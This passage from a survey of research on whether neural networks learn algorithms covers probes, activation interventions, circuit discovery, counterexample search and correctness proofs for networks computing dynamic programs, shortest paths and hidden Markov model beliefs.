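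Storing the right cells also does not establish that a network computed them by the rule, because it could have obtained the same values another way. To apply the recurrence at position j, the network has to fetch the symbol b stored at position i. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore examined attention. After subtracting the average attention for each distance, they found that the ends of stretches attended most to the nearest earlier ends, which is where the network would need to fetch the symbol from.

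Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence of a method like dynamic programming, while accepting that identifying the exact version is nearly impossible. The network with fixed averages weakens their argument, because the probes recovered its grammar symbols just as well even though its attention could not target the ends of stretches. The attention pattern is therefore not necessary for storing the cells, and it does not show what a network does with the information it retrieves. A direct test would replace the stored b with another symbol and check whether the symbol at j changes as the grammar requires, but their evidence consists of probes and attention patterns.

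### Changing the written steps

Interventions are easier when a model writes the table as text, because a researcher can edit a cell directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to write out the table of best sums for the grid problem above. On 4 × 4 grids, they replaced one written value with a random number, let the model continue, and compared its answer with the one the recurrence gives for the edited table.

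The model's answer usually matched the one implied by the edited values, significantly more often than in a similar test on multiplication. The later steps therefore used the written values as inputs. Dziri and colleagues had found right answers after wrong steps, which left open whether they did. Some matches are weak evidence, though, because lowering a cell off the best path does not change the correct answer.

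In multiplication, the most common cause of failure was a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still wrote 7967 as the product, apparently by copying the number instead of assembling it from the digits.

The researchers also tested how much of the recurrence the model could apply between one written value and the next. In 5 × 5 tables, they merged neighbouring cells into single tokens, so the model had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding at once. It did well when the merged values had one or two digits, but accuracy fell almost to zero on larger values. The model could not reliably apply the rule several times internally, although it could apply it once per written cell.

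### Information that a network holds but does not use

A hidden Markov model is a system that moves at random between hidden states, each of which produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The forward recurrence computes how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. Let A(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j, and B(j, o) the probability that state j produces symbol o. Then

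b_t(j) = B(j, o_t) · Σ_i A(i, j) · b_{t−1}(i) / Z_t

Here b_t(j) is the probability of state j after t symbols, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two states, each with a 90% chance of persisting, and the symbol x has probability 80% in the first state and 20% in the second. If the states start out equally likely, one x raises the probability of the first state to 80%. The state may change before the next symbol, which lowers that probability to 74%, and a second x raises it to 92%. The probabilities b_t(j), together called the belief, summarise everything in the past that helps predict the next symbol.

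*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested existing language models, without further training, on long symbol sequences from 75 such systems. As the sequences grew, the models' predictions generally approached those of the forward recurrence with the true probabilities. The models did not receive A or B, so they had to infer the rule's constants as well as apply the rule.

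In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe recovered the belief almost perfectly from nearly every layer. Dai and colleagues then replaced the activations at one position with those from another sequence that implied a different hidden state. In later layers, this moved the model's prediction towards the one for the other sequence. The probe already fitted well in the first three layers, but when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, replacing activations there had no effect, even when the whole vector was replaced. This may be because later layers gather the earlier symbols again from other positions. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe also fitted well, but replacing the activations failed entirely.

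Dai and colleagues compared several quantities that the model might be computing. A prediction based on only the last symbol was easy to read from the activations, whether the system's hidden state changed quickly or slowly. Changing that prediction steered the model in the fast systems but had essentially no effect in the slow ones. Across both, the quantity with the strongest effect was a prediction from a short window of recent symbols, weighted by what had followed them earlier in the sequence. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the belief about the hidden state from a limited window instead of updating it step by step.

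The interventions alone do not settle this, because changing the true belief also steered the model, and a window of symbols often implies nearly the same belief. In the fast system, the influence of the hidden state halves at each step, so only about 6% remains after four steps. In the slow system, it falls by a tenth per step, so about two-thirds remains after four steps. The slow system is therefore the better test, and in that system the model's predictions came to match the window method's after 64 symbols.

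A probe can also pick out the wrong part of the activations even when the network does use the quantity. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why. Divide the activations into uncorrelated directions, and let v be the variance along one of them and c its covariance with the target. The probe's weight on that direction is

w = c / (v + p)

where p is a penalty on large weights, and p = 0 in ordinary regression. A direction that barely varies, with v = 0.0001 and c = 0.001, gets a weight of 10, while one with v = 4 and c = 1 gets only 0.25. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.24. Ordinary regression can therefore rely mainly on tiny variations that the network never uses.

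Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on a four-layer Transformer trained on a three-state hidden Markov model. They used every sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error could not affect the fit. They changed the belief along the directions each probe used and compared the network's next prediction with the correct one for the new belief. The last row shows results for directions chosen to make interventions succeed.

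| Method | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Intervening with the probe that predicted the belief most accurately had almost no effect on the output. A single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of that probe's squared weight. Testing on held-out sequences did not reveal the problem, because the probe's error there was still only about a tenth of the penalised probe's.

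This result also shows that a failed intervention does not prove that a network ignores the information being probed. The other two methods demonstrated that the network used the belief, but an experimenter with only the first probe would have wrongly concluded that it did not. A penalty helps, but Emneby and colleagues chose its size by testing interventions, and their theory does not guarantee that a penalised probe finds the right directions. Dai and colleagues used a penalty and restricted their probes to the directions with the most variance, which guards against this error.

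### Whether the next value follows from the last ones

Another intervention changes the input so that formulas that gave the same answer now give different ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained small Transformers on sequences in which each number is a fixed combination of earlier ones, modulo 127. The rules included q_t = q_{t−1} + q_{t−2} and q_t = 2q_{t−1} + 3q_{t−2}. In some experiments a tag before each number identified the rule, and in others the network had to infer a single rule from the sequence.

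In tagged sequences, Chen and colleagues replaced all the numbers with random ones. A network that applies the named rule to the last two numbers should be unaffected, while one that relies on regularities in the whole sequence should fail. All four networks trained on complete sequences gave the rule's answer every time. They also attended to earlier numbers, but their answers evidently did not depend on them.

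Four other networks were trained with 10% of the numbers hidden. Two of them gave the first rule's answer on only 29% and 59% of the random inputs, although they always applied the second rule correctly. Networks trained this way may learn substitute formulas that avoid a hidden number. If q_{t−1} is missing, for example, 2q_{t−2} + q_{t−3} gives the first rule's answer in any sequence that follows that rule, but not in a random one.

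When the network had to infer the rule, the tests began with six random numbers, followed by two that obeyed one of the rules. Five networks then predicted the next number with at least 98% accuracy. A single formula could also achieve this without identifying the rule, because every sequence that follows either rule also satisfies

q_t = 3q_{t−1} + 2q_{t−2} − 5q_{t−3} − 3q_{t−4}

A further test makes this explanation unlikely. Chen and colleagues varied the fourth-to-last number while keeping the last three fixed. The formula would then usually be wrong, but the networks were still right in 91.6% to 99.6% of cases.

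One of the five had a single layer. In one-layer networks of this kind, linear probes could not identify which rule was in force, with an accuracy of only about 50%. The network must have distinguished the rules in a form that these probes could not read, so a linear probe's failure does not prove that information is absent.

Longer rules can have simpler equivalents that work at every later step. If each number is the sum of the previous three, then q_t also equals 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4}, which uses two numbers instead of three. This formula cannot predict the fourth number, because it reaches back four places and only three earlier numbers exist. Networks trained on such rules readily learned the shorter formula and struggled with the first predictions. Giving the first prediction 40 times as much weight in training produced accuracy patterns consistent with the intended rule. A test of size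 generalisation that scored only later numbers would not have revealed the difference.

### Ten connections that compute shortest paths

Probes and interventions on single values leave most of a network unexplained, so researchers also look for a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding circuits in graph networks. The method compares a normal input with a corrupted one, estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference in output, and joins the most important connections into complete paths from input to output.

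They applied it to a graph network trained to compute distances over at most two steps of Bellman–Ford. The training graphs had up to 6 nodes and the test graphs up to 200. A penalty in training pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. The circuit contained 10 of the network's 18,240 connections. On the test graphs, the relative error summed over all nodes averaged 0.058 per graph for the full network, 0.055 for the circuit alone, and 21,871 for the network without the circuit.

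This evidence is unusually complete because the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the result and small enough to inspect. But the architecture already took the minimum over neighbours, so training only had to find the addition and a way to pass on the distances. The network also had separate weights for each of its two rounds, so the result does not show that it could repeat one update many times.

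He and colleagues then trained a similar network to output both distances and whether the source could reach each node. It classified reachability correctly for every node in the test graphs, but its circuit contained no separate breadth-first search. If x is the internal value that represents a node's distance, the reachability score was

−0.2927x + 2.6463

The network marks a node as reachable when this score is positive, which happens when x is below about 9.0. Reachability does not depend on edge lengths, so making every edge much longer should change no answers, but it could push x past the threshold. Testing on larger graphs had not revealed this shortcut.

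A circuit can also faithfully reproduce the behavior of a network that performs an algorithm badly. He and colleagues found circuits in a network trained on seven graph tasks at once, though the network's test accuracy on one of them, depth-first search, was only 36.4%. The circuits for Bellman–Ford and two other algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped considerably, so the network reused connections for related tasks, but those connections do not necessarily implement the textbook update.

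### A faithful map and wrong turns

A network can fail a test even if it has learned the rule. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined a Transformer trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the network predicts the next turn. Tracking the taxi involves a simple recurrence, since each position depends only on the previous position and the latest turn. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a street map from the network's predictions, found it incoherent, and concluded that the network had not learned the real map.

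The activations contained a much better map. For 99.6% of intersections, a simple linear method could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. To test the streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the signal for one intersection, gave the network a turn to make, and measured which intersection's signal grew most. This is close to the ideal test of a recurrence, because it replaces one state and checks the next. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%, so the network had learned much of the rule but did not follow it everywhere.

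The network also appears to carry the position forward instead of recalculating it from the start. Erasing its record of earlier positions made the current intersection harder to read, while erasing the earlier turns did not.

Of the long rides between distant points, 8.5% contained a turn that the street map doesn't allow. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of these errors to interference. The network represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space where 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation, so many directions overlap. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the network may then output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal, which was true of only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides. Removing the interfering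 position signals reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

The network therefore does not execute the position rule reliably on long rides, largely because its state becomes corrupted and not because it lacks the map. This distinction affects how to repair a network. In the breadth-first search networks of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, resetting the hidden state similarly fixed most of the failures without changing any weights.

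Another remedy is to round the state after every step, much as Feng and colleagues' construction rounds each cell. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on graphs of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, in which each node's value depends on earlier nodes, as in a dynamic-programming table. The paper's looped Transformer converted its state into discrete symbols after every loop. During training, it was given the correct node values as hints and also learned to correct deliberately inserted errors. After training on graphs of up to 32 nodes, it got every node right on nearly all graphs of 128 nodes. Without the rounding and error correction, accuracy declined gradually as the graphs grew.

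Altabaa and colleagues also examined how their looped networks compute a node's value. The first layer of the repeated block finds the names of the earlier nodes that the calculation needs, and the second uses those names to fetch the nodes' values. A perceptron then does the modular addition.

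## What a perfect test score leaves open, and what proofs add

A network can pass every test a researcher runs and still be wrong on an untested input. How much a perfect score shows depends on the number of test inputs and how the researcher chose them. Proofs can cover inputs of every size, but so far only for networks with restricted designs.

### What n correct answers establish

A network that gets a fraction p of inputs wrong passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a network makes no errors on n tests, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3%. The search-tree programs that Mohsenvand found by enumeration were right on all 32 official test tables, but that score alone is compatible with a 9% error rate on such tables.

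The limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and rare errors can become common on larger inputs. Suppose a network computes one cell in a million wrongly, and one wrong cell makes the whole table wrong. The edit-distance table for two 8-letter strings has 64 cells besides the base cases, so only about one table in 16,000 would be wrong, and 1,000 random tests would have a 94% chance of finding no errors. The table for two 1,000-letter strings has a million cells, and 63% of such tables would be wrong.

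Other cases stay rare in random tests of any practical size. In binary addition, a carry passes through a column only if exactly one of the two bits is 1, which happens half the time with random bits. A carry that runs through 50 columns almost never occurs, even in 2,000-bit numbers. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned binary arithmetic on 20-bit numbers and made no errors on random 2,000-bit ones. Researchers later found that it failed on long carries and symmetric inputs. Papazov and colleagues therefore also test their own networks on numbers made of one repeated digit.

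### Searching for a wrong answer

A researcher can search for an input that the network gets wrong instead of sampling inputs. Lee and colleagues did this for the Python programs extracted from their Transformers. A verifier translates the network and the task's definition into logical constraints, and a solver looks for an input for which the output violates the definition. Lee and colleagues accept a counterexample only if running the extracted program confirms the error.

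Two of their programs had perfect scores on random tests, but the verifier found errors in both. One labels each number in a list with how often it occurs. Given seven 4s, it should output 7 at every position, but it output 6. Its code shows that it counted to seven correctly but could not output 7, because no training example had needed that answer. The other program, which sorts lists, returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 when given six 3s.

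Lee and colleagues also ran a second counting network on all 335,922 lists of one to seven numbers drawn from six values. It was wrong on 42 of them, each with a value that appeared six or seven times. A test of 2,000 lists drawn evenly from the whole set would include none of those 42 about 78% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts to the training data, all five retrained networks were right on every list.

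Similar changes helped on some other tasks. The table gives the best result for each task after these attempts.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each value | 100% | 100% | no errors up to 7 numbers |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | no errors up to 6 numbers |
| Counting equally common values | 100% | 100% | no errors up to 7 numbers |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | errors |
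| Matching one type of bracket | 99.89% | 98.60% | errors |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.54% | 96.50% | errors |
| Addition with lettered digits | 97.84% | 84.22% | errors |
| Addition | 94.09% | 76.30% | errors |
| Frequency ranking | 86.18% | 57.60% | errors |

The reversal program has a sequence accuracy of 99.79%, but it fails on a list of only three numbers, turning 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. Success on sorting was also unreliable, since only one of five networks trained with the final method passed the full check.

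These searches take much longer as the lists grow. For the third task in the table, the solver needed about 100 minutes for lists of six numbers and had not finished after eight hours for lists of seven. Lee and colleagues then ran the program on all 279,936 lists of that length. Each additional number multiplies the count by six, and finding no errors at one length does not rule out errors at the next.

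### Changing the input without changing the answer

A recoding test changes the input but should not change the answer. An algorithm that only compares numbers must put 2, 5, 3 in the same order as their cubes, 8, 125, 27. The tester does not need to know the right order, because if the network orders the two lists differently, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Shortest paths require a different change because they depend on sums. If a direct road has length 3 and a detour consists of two roads of length 2, the direct road is shorter. After cubing, it has length 27 and the detour only 16. Mohsenvand instead assigns a number φ to each town and changes the length W of the road from u to v to

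W′(u, v) = W(u, v) + φ(u) − φ(v)

The added terms for the intermediate towns cancel along a route, so the length of every route from a to b changes by the same amount, φ(a) − φ(b), and the shortest route stays the same.

Mohsenvand applied such changes to 41 comparison-only networks, and none of their 5,303,808 answers changed. A theorem already guarantees this for networks of that design, so the test confirms that the code matches the theorem. It doesn't show that the answers are right, because a network that gave the same answer to every input would also pass.

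Recoding the inputs changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers on Bellman–Ford for the mixed network, which takes in the numbers directly. Its official test score was almost perfect, even though its answers depended heavily on something the algorithm ignores. But some of the recodings make many routes almost equally long, which makes this test harder than one on ordinary inputs.

The test exposed a weakness in one network with a perfect score. Mohsenvand's bit-passing network for depth-first search got every parent right on the official 64-node graphs but lost accuracy on 128-node graphs. It received the nodes' positions as numbers, although the algorithm uses only their order. Squaring the positions preserves that order, yet it changed up to 669 of the network's 2,048 answers.

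### Proving a trained network right at every size

Mohsenvand proved that 23 trained comparison-only networks answer correctly on inputs of every size. Twenty of them answer questions about ancestry from statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". The other three work out who is older than whom. A separate language model with fixed weights reads the individual sentences, and the trained network chains them together.

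Ancestry is a reachability problem, which a dynamic program can solve by combining chains through a middle person. Let R(t, a, b) be 1 if a chain of at most 2^t parent links leads from a down to b, and 0 otherwise. The stated links give R(0, a, b), and then

R(t+1, a, b) = max { R(t, a, b), R(t, a, k) · R(t, k, b) for every person k }

The product is 1 only if both halves of the chain exist. The same rule determines every cell from cells of the previous round, and ten rounds cover chains of up to 1,024 links.

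The networks learned only from yes-or-no answers to questions with at most 16 statements. When a 7-billion-parameter language model read the sentences, six networks answered every test question correctly, including those with 1,000 statements. But the test had only 96 questions of that size, so each network could still plausibly have an error rate of 3%. The proof removes this uncertainty because it is based on the weights.

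The network stores three bits for each pair of mentions of people. In each loop, it applies learned tests to the pairs (a, k) and (k, b), and turns on a bit for (a, b) if both pairs pass for some k. Each test starts with a number that depends on the pair's input pattern, adds a weight for each bit that is already on, and passes the pair if the total is above zero. The pattern records only whether a statement or the question links the two mentions and in which direction, whether they name the same person, and whether each one belongs to the question. There are few patterns and only eight combinations of three bits, so a script can list every case in a table that fully describes what the trained tests do.

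Two restrictions in the design make a proof possible. Bits never turn off, and the weights on them are never negative, so an additional bit can only help a pair pass a test. Likewise, more bits can never change the final output from yes to no.

For questions whose answer is no, the proof reduces every possible set of statements to one small template. Suppose the question is whether X is an ancestor of Y. Call X and all of X's descendants reachable, and everyone else unreachable. Y is unreachable because the answer is no. Any child of a reachable parent is also a descendant of X, so no statement can pair a reachable parent with an unreachable child. That leaves three kinds of statement: both people are reachable, both are unreachable, or only the child is reachable. The template contains one statement of each kind and the question.

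Every mention in a real set of statements corresponds to a mention in the template with the same kind of person in the same place. The proof shows, one loop at a time, that any bit that is on for a real pair is also on for the corresponding template pair once the template has stopped changing. If a bit turns on for (a, b) through k, then (a, k) and (k, b) passed their tests. The corresponding template pairs have at least the same bits, and the finite table confirms that they pass too. A false yes on any set of statements would therefore also appear on the template, so one run on the template is enough to rule it out.

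For questions whose answer is yes, some chain of parent links leads from X to Y. Other statements can only add bits, so it is enough to show that the network says yes to the chain alone. The script looks for a set of bits S with two properties. Every single link must have S after some number of loops t₀, and a longer stretch must gain S one loop after both of its halves have it. A chain of L links then produces a yes within

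t₀ + ⌈log₂ L⌉ + 1

loops, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A chain of nine links needs at most t₀ + 5. The network's own number of loops also grows with the logarithm of the input size, and the script checks that it is always large enough.

This splitting argument covers 21 of the 23 networks. Mohsenvand extended it after seeing which networks it missed, and the more general version covers all 23. Choosing an argument after seeing the results would weaken a statistical test but not a proof. The proof-checking program Lean also verified the argument for nine of the networks, although a script outside Lean extracted the tables from the weights.

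The splitting argument shows that the network's answers are correct and that it builds long chains by joining shorter ones through a middle item, as the recurrence does. The design included the search over middle items, but the network had to learn the tests and a useful meaning for the three bits.

The proof assumes that nobody is their own ancestor, that each statement and question names two different people, and that the network receives correct information about names and directions. Outside these conditions, the networks can give different answers. When a question names the same person twice, six of the 20 ancestry networks always output yes, 13 output yes only if a statement also names that person, and one always outputs no. The proof also doesn't cover the language model's reading of the sentences. The 7-billion-parameter model read 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences correctly.

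Five other training runs did not learn the task, and the checks rejected all of them. One of these networks has a fault that a proof can catch but a test might miss. It extends its chains step by step instead of joining halves, so it needs 200 loops for a chain of 100 statements instead of the planned 11. With unlimited loops, it was right on all 3,000 random sets of statements. With the planned number, it was wrong on four of them. At that error rate, a test of 1,000 random sets would find no errors about a quarter of the time.

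### Other proofs about learned algorithms

Mohsenvand describes an earlier approach, discrete neural algorithmic reasoning, that allows a similar proof for networks trained on hints. Each node's state must come from a fixed set, and attention selects items instead of averaging them, so a researcher can check every transition and prove the network correct for graphs of any size. The hints give the network the true state at every step during training, and it runs for the true number of steps. When trained without hints, the network labelled only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

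Papazov and colleagues use a weaker training signal. Their network moves around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learns from recordings of an expert program, which show what the program read, what it wrote and how it moved, but not its internal state. The network's state is a vector h. When the network reads the symbol x, it replaces h with A[x]h, where A[x] is a learned matrix. Two other matrices score the possible symbols to write and moves to make.

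A network with 891 weights added 5,000-digit binary numbers correctly after training on 25 recordings of additions with at most three digits per number. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 1s took more than 50 million consecutive correct actions. But the training data did not determine the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues built an incorrect controller with 14 states, only three more than the expert's, that matches the expert on every addition of numbers with up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones.

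They also proved that no general procedure can take two such controllers and calculate a test length that would settle whether they always agree. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* does guarantee such a length for a class of Transformers. But a controller with an unlimited grid can run any program, so a procedure that calculated the length would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

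Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted a finite list of states and transitions from each trained network. One method groups nearby hidden vectors and treats each group as a state. Another uses networks whose matrices contain probabilities and keeps only the most likely transition. They proved that eight extracted controllers agree exactly with the expert on all valid inputs. To do this, they matched each state to a phase of the expert's algorithm and checked that every transition preserves the match. The controllers cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and an interpreter that can simulate any Turing machine with a binary alphabet. The interpreter could fill an edit-distance table if someone wrote the program for it on the grid, but the network would not have learned the recurrence, which would be part of the input.

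The proofs apply to the extracted controllers, and extending them to the original networks requires a further assumption. For the probability-based networks, the assumption is that the hidden vector stays within a distance ε of an exact state, however long the run. The network then always chooses the right action if that action's score exceeds every other by at least μ, rounding changes each score by at most ρ, and μ > ε + 2ρ. Papazov and colleagues support the assumption with measurements but do not prove it. Mohsenvand's proof does not need such an assumption, because its table comes directly from the trained weights and lists every case.

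Another kind of theorem predicts the result of training in advance. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where a formula gives the average output after training. They divided an algorithm's state into small blocks and provided one training example for each local rule, such as "two 1s give a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1". Training a network to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, although there are about a million possible pairs.

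On a new input, several of these rules apply at once. A single network's output varies with its random starting weights, but the average over a large enough group of networks shows which bits should be 1. Rounding then gives the exact next state, and repeating the process for at most 20 steps completes the 10-bit addition. The theorem guarantees this with high probability, and it also covers multiplication and an instruction that can run any program when repeated. However, Papazov and colleagues point out that the method needs retraining whenever the memory grows, and that they tested trained networks only on rearranging bits because the groups needed for arithmetic would have required too much computation.

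| Approach | Training signal | What the proof covers | Input size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenvand | yes-or-no answers | the trained networks, if they receive correct inputs | any |
| Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning | the true state at every step | the trained networks' transitions | any |
| Papazov and colleagues | an expert's visible actions | controllers extracted from the networks | any |
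| Back de Luca and colleagues | one example per local rule | the likely result of training very wide networks | fixed before training |

### What the restrictions cost

The restrictions that make these proofs possible also limit what the networks can do. Mohsenvand's bits work well when the input facts are reliable, but a wrong bit can never turn off and may spread to many pairs. On CLUTRR, a benchmark of human-written short stories about families, the network with bits answered 34.6% of questions correctly, little better than the language model alone at 33.3%. Replacing the bits with scores based on the language model's confidence raised this to 56.5%, but the proof does not cover that version. The probability-based networks of Papazov and colleagues make extraction easy but were harder to train and could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

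Numbers are a more serious obstacle for dynamic programming. Comparison-only networks cannot carry a growing count from one loop to the next, which Mohsenvand identifies as the reason they fail at string matching. They would be unable to handle the growing values in an edit-distance table for the same reason.

Edit distance has a way around this. Changing one string by a single letter changes the distance by at most 1, so neighbouring cells in a row or column differ by −1, 0 or 1. Let a be the value above minus the diagonal value, and b the value to the left minus the diagonal value. The recurrence then becomes

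new value − diagonal value = min { a + 1, b + 1, c }

where c is again 0 or 1, depending on whether the letters match. There are only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases, few enough to check one by one, and the differences are enough for the traceback. Reporting the distance itself would still require adding up the differences along an edge of the table. None of these proofs covers a network of this kind, and the method does not extend to every dynamic program. In a knapsack table, neighbouring cells can differ by the full value of an item, so if the values have no upper limit, no finite list of cases is complete.
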